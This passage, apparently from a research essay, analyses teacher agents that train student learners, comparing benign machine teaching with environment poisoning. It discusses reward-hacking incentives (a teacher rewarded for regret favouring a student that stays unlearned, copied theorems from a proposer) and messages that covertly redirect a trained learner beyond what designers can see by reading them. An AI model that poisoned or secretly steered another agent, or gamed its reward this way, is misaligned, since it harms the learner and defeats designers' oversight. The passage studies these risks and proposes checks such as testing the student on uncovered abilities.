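The same symmetry appears in reinforcement learning. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) studies an "interested party" that offers an agent limited extra rewards to make it behave as the party would like. Examples include a teacher who gives a student gold stars and a firm that offers a consumer discounts. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes) extends the idea to other limited changes in an agent's environment. Its general definition allows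 for an altruistic designer whose goal includes the agent's benefit, but the rest of the paper considers only goals based on the agent's decisions and the changes made to its environment. Dennis and colleagues cite this line of work as a forerunner of their own.

In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) study hostile teaching, in which an attacker alters the environment so that an agent learns the attacker's chosen policy. They note that poisoning is mathematically equivalent to machine teaching with an adversary as the teacher. They even list Zhang and Parkes's paper among earlier studies of poisoning attacks.

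Their results also show that an attacker who can change the agent's rewards can always make the target policy the best one, while an attacker who can change only how the environment responds to actions may fail. How much the rewards must change depends on how much worse the target policy is than its alternatives in the original environment, and no change is needed if the target is already the best by the required margin. A teacher that wants what the task already rewards therefore has less to change than one that wants something else. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020), a longer version of the work, again concludes that an attacker can teach any target policy "under mild conditions".

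By analogy, a proposer that writes its own answer key has more power over its student than one that only builds mazes, because the key determines which answers earn a reward. The analogy is loose, since the theorems concern agents in small, fully specified environments.

Checking each example for truth doesn't separate teaching from poisoning either. Some learning algorithms shrink their estimates towards zero to guard against noise. Suppose such a student has to learn that a line has slope 1, and the shrinkage strength is also 1. It learns a slope of 0.5 from the true point (1, 1) and the correct slope from the false point (1, 2). A student that sees only the heights of basketball players will also overestimate the average height of the population, even if every measurement is accurate.

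Machine teaching usually assumes that the teacher knows the target model, whereas a teacher agent has only a reward to maximise. But Zhu and colleagues also allow the teaching risk to be the student's error on an evaluation set, which requires no target model. A reward for measured improvement fits this form directly. Rewards for regret or difficulty don't fit it when the teacher is myopic, because they depend on the student as it was before practising.

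But once a teacher maximises the sum of those rewards over many updates, its total reward depends on what the student becomes. Regret then also becomes a machine-teaching objective, and in the two-round example it favours a student that hasn't learned. A designer who extended a teacher's horizon to improve its planning could therefore change the teacher's target without changing the reward formula.

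### The argument from intended influence

One might still argue that a teacher's influence is harmless because the designer asked for it. Permission to change a student is not approval of every possible change, so the argument needs more than the designer's intention. Its best version has three premises:

1. The designer intends the teacher to change the student.
2. The influence passes through a declared channel, such as the practice tasks, which the designer can check.
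3. The teacher's reward is for real gains by the student, so the two agents want the same thing.

The premise about intention is true but covers only some changes. A designer who rewards $p(1-p)$ intends the student to practise at the right level and then move on, not to stay at a 50% solve rate.

A declared channel has an advantage over hidden influence because designers can record every task, read a sample and reject what they don't want. Bailey and colleagues learned what their judge should penalise by reading the proposer's theorems, and a simple comparison of wording exposed the copied theorems in *CompassPlay*.

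But a designer can't judge the channel's effect on the student from the messages alone, even by inspecting all of them. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, the messages influenced the learner even though they contained nothing it needed for its task. The researchers also prove that such messages can't influence a learner that keeps a separate table entry for every situation, if it starts out treating all messages the same. The influence therefore comes from how a neural network applies what it learns in one situation to others.

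They also prove that a learner guaranteed to find the best policy will still find it, although the messages may slow it down. Neural networks usually have no such guarantee. In another experiment, the second agent used messages during and after training to redirect the trained learner, for example by making a robot arm reach for a different circle. A designer who tested the learner only under ordinary conditions could miss this weakness.

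Checking the channel therefore has to include checking the student. The designer can test the student on abilities that the teacher's reward doesn't cover and compare the results with those of a student trained on random tasks. This takes more work than reading the tasks, but it can detect harm even when the tasks look normal.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about real gains. Experiments by Lu and colleagues support that premise, because the channel and the type of learner stayed the same while the sign of the objective determined whether the influence helped or harmed the learner. A teacher rewarded for the student's success has a reason to use even a powerful channel to help the student.

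However, the reward depends on how the student's gains are measured. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* evaluates the student on the same tasks it practises, so a higher score may not carry over to other tasks. Even with separate reference tasks, the teacher isn't penalised if the student gets worse at something they don't cover. The teacher's interests therefore match the student's only as far as the reference tasks represent what the student should learn, and only if the teacher can't increase its reward by lowering the student's starting score.

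Zhu and colleagues explain that a student can learn from fewer examples if it knows that a teacher selected them to help. A student that trusts its teacher in this way would also be easier to mislead, because it would draw stronger conclusions from each example.

The argument also leaves open whose intention counts. The same designer usually controls both teacher and student when the student is a program, but a human student's aims may differ from the designer's. The firm in Zhang and Parkes's example intends to influence the consumer, but the purchase may not be in the consumer's interest. A tutor rewarded for exam scores could likewise serve a school's goal while neglecting what the student wanted to learn.
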